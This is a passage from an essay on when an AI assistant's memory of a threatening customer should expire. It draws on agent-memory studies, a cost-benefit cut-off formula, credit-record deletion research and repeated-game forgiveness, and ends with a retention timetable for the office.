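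Other tests have similar limits. When Rusu and colleagues deleted 9.8% of a store of 27,021 items, the share of answers judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was so low to begin with that the test could easily miss the loss of something important. *FadeMem* (2026) reports 45% less storage and better retrieval. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, compared six forgetting rules in 300 simulated runs. A mixture of rules did best, with a combined score of about 0.911 for coherence, completed goals, social memory, privacy and cost. An average like this can be high even if the agent has forgotten a fact needed to prevent a death.

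Rare, serious facts are most at risk of being lost. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, wrote 100 conversations in which a user mentions facts such as a drug allergy in passing and needs them much later. With its full memory, a model recalled 97% of the facts. When the researchers compressed the memory to a fifth of its size before the later question, it recalled at most 1%. In 99% of the failures the assistant asked the user for the information again, which is a fairly safe way to fail. Asking wouldn't work with Dorn, since nobody would rely on him to mention that he had threatened the staff. Zhu and colleagues conclude that critical facts need a separate store.

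Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, found a similar problem with safety rules. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly summarise the instructions of 20 real agents, using the prompt from Anthropic's coding tool. After one summary 53% of the safety rules were intact, and after five only 10% were. They then built a system that sorts items by type, keeps safety rules word for word, compresses beliefs and preferences, and may discard accounts of past events. In tests on several collections of agent instructions, it preserved 96% of safety rules over five rounds.

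This is good evidence for keeping a lesson in the assistant's memory and moving the episode elsewhere. But the system treats a sentence as a safety rule if some action could become unsafe without it. "Paul Dorn threatened the staff" would probably pass that test in June, and the system would go on protecting the sentence for years. The test takes no account of time, so the office has to attach an end date itself.

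It also has to check that the memory system deletes records when instructed. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) compared 13 memory system configurations. One, MemPalace, recalled facts well but failed all 385 tests of forgetting.

A developer might prefer to keep an expired note visible and label it "out of date". Vinayaka tested this as an alternative to removing old facts. With correct labels, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points over a memory with no labels. When nearly 40% of the labels were wrong, it fell by about 12 points, even though the model still had every fact. So if the office isn't sure that a note has expired, a person should decide.

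None of these experiments tested how long to keep a warning about a person. To decide that, the office has to compare the harm the warning prevents with the harm it causes.

### A cut-off for person flags

The broker should act on a flag only while the harm it prevents in a year is greater than its cost to the flagged person:

*A* × *q* × *r* × *H* > *C*

- *A* is the share of people with this record, and this much time since the incident, who are still dangerous.
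- *q* is the chance that a dangerous person does harm in the next year.
- *r* is the part of that harm that the precaution prevents.
- *H* is the size of the harm.
- *C* is the cost of a year under the flag, in the same units as *H*.

Only *A* changes with time here, and it falls as the clean-time formula describes. As before, *p* is the share who are dangerous at the start and *k* is how often a dangerous person acts per year. Setting the two sides equal and solving for *t* gives the cut-off:

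*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[ (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × (*qrH*/*C* − 1) ]

If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the flag isn't worth acting on even on the first day.

Suppose *p* and *k* are both 0.5, so half the group is dangerous and each dangerous person acts once in two years on average. Then *q* is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 0.39. Suppose also that the precaution prevents half the harm and *C* is 5. If *H* is 100, the flag prevents 9.8 units of harm a year at first, 5.3 after two years and 3.6 after three. The cut-off is about 2.2 years when *H* is 100 and about 7.3 years when *H* is 1,000. A harm ten times as bad therefore justifies keeping the flag only about three times as long, because the dangerous share of the group falls quickly.

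Nobody knows these inputs for threats to an AI agent, and the answer is very sensitive to some of them.

| Assumption changed | Cut-off if *H* = 100 | Cut-off if *H* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 1 in 20 is dangerous at the start, not half | Never worth it | 1.4 years |
| A dangerous person acts once in ten years, not two | Never worth it | 21.4 years |
| The precaution prevents 10% of the harm, not half | Never worth it | 3.9 years |
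| A year under the flag costs 1, not 5 | 5.9 years | 10.6 years |

The third row is the most awkward case because dangerous people rarely act, so a year of precautions prevents less harm, but a year without incident is also weaker evidence that someone is safe. The flag is then pointless for a moderate harm but could last for decades for a serious one. The formula cannot settle a dispute between two managers who disagree about *k*, but they can use it to identify what they disagree about.

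The last row is more useful because the broker controls *C*, the yearly burden on Dorn. Suppose that one in 100 people who write a message like his is dangerous, *H* is 1,000, and the other numbers stay as in the first example. A precaution with a *C* of 5 is then never justified. If *C* is 1, the precaution is justified for about 1.4 years, and if *C* is 0.1, for about six. Referring Dorn's questions about staff to the manager has a low *C*, while refusing to renew his policy could have one far above 5. The office should therefore set a separate end date for each use of a record.

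### When the harm is a death

If the manager values a life at 1,000,000 units, the cut-off in the first example is 21 years. By then, the formula gives a dangerous share of about one in 40,000. No study could confirm a share that small, and the true share probably doesn't fall that far, because some people who seemed safe become dangerous again.

A worse problem is that the rule could require the broker to flag every customer permanently. Suppose one ordinary customer in 50,000 attacks somebody in a given year. With *r* at 0.5, a precaution against an ordinary customer would prevent 10 units of harm a year, more than its cost of 5. In *Gaughran*, the European Court of Human Rights saw the same danger in the government's argument, which would have justified keeping data on everyone.

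To avoid this, the broker should count only how much more risk Dorn poses than other customers. When his risk is close to theirs, the flag should end, even if the remaining danger is terrible. Any further protection should apply to everyone, such as a locked inner door or a second person at the front desk. These measures also work against an attacker who has never written to the office.

### What borrowers do when a flag disappears

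A rule about forgetting can also change how people behave, and the best evidence for this comes from consumer credit. American credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's file after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, used credit files to follow people past that date. The law fixes the date in advance, so a sudden change in someone's credit then is unlikely to come from a new job or a recovery from illness.

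The effect was strongest for people with fairly good credit. Their scores jumped past those of 19% of the population, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. But the gain in scores disappeared within a year, a pattern Musto calls "market efficiency in reverse". By 18 months, scores were lower than predicted from the files that still showed the bankruptcy. People whose flag had been removed also borrowed more and fell behind on payments more often than others who had started with similar scores.

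The 18-month figure comes from only 96 people, though a larger group of 2,888 showed the same reversal. Lenders were apparently right to consider the bankruptcy even after ten years. The new borrowing may also have caused some of the missed payments, in which case the flag had been protecting people from debts they could not afford.

Results were better in Sweden, which in October 2003 shortened the average life of a default record from three and a half years to three. Bos and Nakamura found that banks became stricter and that the affected borrowers defaulted more often. But borrowers obtained more credit on balance, total defaults did not rise, and the improvement in credit scores after a record was removed lasted at least two years. Swedish default records include parking tickets and forgotten bills, which may reveal less about a person than a bankruptcy does. Dorn's single email may be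 more like these records than like a bankruptcy, but a change of six months is weak evidence for choosing between three years and forever.

Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, use a mathematical model to explain how forgetting can weaken or strengthen incentives. Entrepreneurs in the model borrow for one project after another, and risky ones can improve their chances of success by working harder. If lenders will later forget a failure, entrepreneurs have less reason to work hard to avoid it. After a failure, forgetting restores their reputation, so they pay less interest and again have something to lose. Forgetting does more good than harm if the extra work isn't too burdensome and there aren't too many risky borrowers. Forgetting every failure immediately is best only in extreme cases.

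For someone like Dorn, a temporary flag probably loses little deterrence compared with a permanent one. Suppose a person cares 10% less about each further year than about the one before. A three-year flag then has 27% of the deterrent force of a permanent one, and a ten-year flag has 65%. For someone who cares 30% less about each further year, the figures are 66% and 97%. A person who writes a threat in a rage is probably closer to the 30% case.

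Elul and Gottardi also argue that the law has to require forgetting, because no lender would agree to ignore useful information. Where the law lets a business keep using its own records, promising Dorn a particular end date would make it harder for the office to change its mind later.

Other studies suggest limiting what a record is used for as well as how long it lasts. *Bad Credit No Problem* found that removing American bankruptcy flags increased borrowing but had no effect on employment or earnings. The removed flags still predicted trouble with credit but not how people did at work, so employers had no good reason to look at them. By contrast, *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* found that people in Sweden were more likely to have a job and earned more when their default records disappeared sooner.

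Deleting records can also harm people who never had one. After American credit bureaus removed many public records in 2017, people whose records were removed got more credit. But *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that, among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from groups in which records were common. Lenders seem to have used group membership to guess who had a record, much as employers did after ban-the-box laws.

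### Forgiveness in repeated games

Another argument against permanent punishment comes from game theory. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting always scores higher. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of punishment can keep them cooperating.

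The harshest strategy is to cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever. This works perfectly as long as nobody makes a mistake. But suppose each player has a 1% chance of defecting by accident in any round. The chance that neither does so is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, in one round, and 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, over 50 rounds. So in nearly two out of three games, an accident will have led the players to punish each other by then.

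*Tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's last move, does better, but one accident can start a feud in which the players take turns retaliating until another accident stops them. *Generous tit-for-tat* sometimes cooperates after a defection. If it forgives one defection in three, an accident leads to two acts of retaliation on average. The table shows how often two players with the same strategy cooperate in the long run when each move has a 1% chance of being switched to the other by mistake.

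| Response to a defection | Cooperative moves in the long run |
|---|---|
| Defect forever | 1% |
| Always retaliate once | 50% |
| Retaliate two times out of three | 97% |

A player can also forgive too often. Someone who defects once against generous tit-for-tat gains 2 points in that round, then risks losing 3 in the next. If *g* is the chance of forgiveness, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − *g*). With these payoffs, the expected loss is smaller than the gain when *g* is above one third, so forgiving more often than that rewards defection.

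The assistant and Dorn can make the same kinds of error. He may write something he doesn't mean, or the assistant may read hostility into a joke, and a permanent flag makes either mistake permanent. But in the game, a defection loses a player a few points and both players carry on, whereas the worst kind of defection here could kill the receptionist. The argument therefore supports forgiving rudeness fairly freely, but it doesn't show that the office should drop a precaution that protects someone's life.

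### Waiting out the clock

Dorn could behave well until the flag expires and then misbehave again. Elul and Gottardi cite a model by Liu and Skrzypacz with a similar pattern. When others can see only part of a player's history, the player behaves well until the bad moves drop out of view, exploits the good reputation, and then has to rebuild it.

In that model, the player still behaves well while waiting. If Dorn is polite for three years only because he wants the flag to expire, the staff get three years without threats. Musto suggests that the prospect of having a bankruptcy flag removed may similarly encourage people to borrow carefully until then.

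The worry is more serious if a repeat offender looks like a first offender each time. Suppose a customer threatens the staff every three years and one month. If the office deletes every trace after three years, the manager will treat each threat as the first. If the office seals the note after one year and deletes it two years later, the customer can still return with no record, but only after three years without a threat. New York's reset makes this harder, because any new conviction before the sealing date delays the sealing of the old one. The office could likewise keep the first note longer after a new threat, and give the second threat a longer period than the first.

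A customer could also wait out the flag by avoiding the office. The manager should therefore consider contacts as well as time, since a year without contact is little evidence of how the customer would behave. But Dorn shouldn't have to keep writing to a broker he has left to get the flag removed. If he is no longer a customer, the assistant has no use for the flag, so the office can seal it at once and reconsider if he returns.

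No expiry rule will stop an attacker who is willing to wait. A permanent flag wouldn't reliably stop him either, because he could use another name or walk in without writing first.

### Rules for the office

These considerations suggest a timetable for the June note. The exact periods are judgments, and a more serious threat would justify longer ones.

| Time since the threat | How the assistant treats Dorn | What the office keeps |
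|---|---|---|
| First two working days | Passes questions about staff to the manager | The email and a provisional flag |
| Up to one year | The same, if the manager has confirmed the flag | The email and a flag with an end date |
| One to three years | Like any other customer | A sealed note, which the manager can open after a new threat or another refused claim |
| After three years | Like any other customer | Nothing, unless a legal claim requires the original email |

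The flag should never affect Dorn's premium, his renewal or the speed of ordinary replies. It should lapse if the manager doesn't confirm it within two working days. A simple program outside the assistant can alert the manager when the insurer refuses another of Dorn's claims, so the assistant doesn't need to see the sealed note.

The office should notify Dorn soon after the manager confirms the flag. Its letter can quote his message and explain that the manager will answer any questions about the staff for the next year. It should also give the end date and invite his side of the story. It need not mention the receptionist, because his own email is enough. If the manager has a specific reason to fear that a letter would provoke Dorn, the office can delay it, but should record the reason and reconsider a month later.

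An *appeal* should go to somebody who didn't approve the flag. In a small office, that may have to be the owner or an outside mediator. The precaution can continue during the appeal because it inconveniences Dorn so little. If he shows that somebody else used his email account, the office should immediately delete the flag and everything derived from it.

*Human review* comes at the end of the first year. The manager should look at how often Dorn has been in touch and whether anything similar has happened. Any extension should require a new fact and last no more than another year. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends this kind of check before an old memory influences any high-impact action, and describes the safest default as "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence".

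A chatbot company can't have a person review every mild flag on hundreds of millions of accounts. It can set an automatic expiry date for flags that only make answers more cautious, such as those in OpenAI's safety summaries, and save its reviewers for bans and reports to the police. In the earlier example of a monthly test, if flags expired after one year, the share of harmless users with a flag would stay at 11% instead of climbing to 70% over ten years.

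The lesson from March needs a different rule. It names nobody, so its main drawback is the time colleagues spend confirming addresses. It can stay until the office changes its mail program or the supplier replaces the model. The supplier can then test whether the assistant still needs it. The sealed account of the episode should last as long as Hannah Reid might claim compensation or a regulator might ask about the leak. After that, the office should delete her name and Hannah Reeve's. The manager should put these dates in the office calendar, because the assistant can't see the sealed record and so can't remind anyone to delete it.
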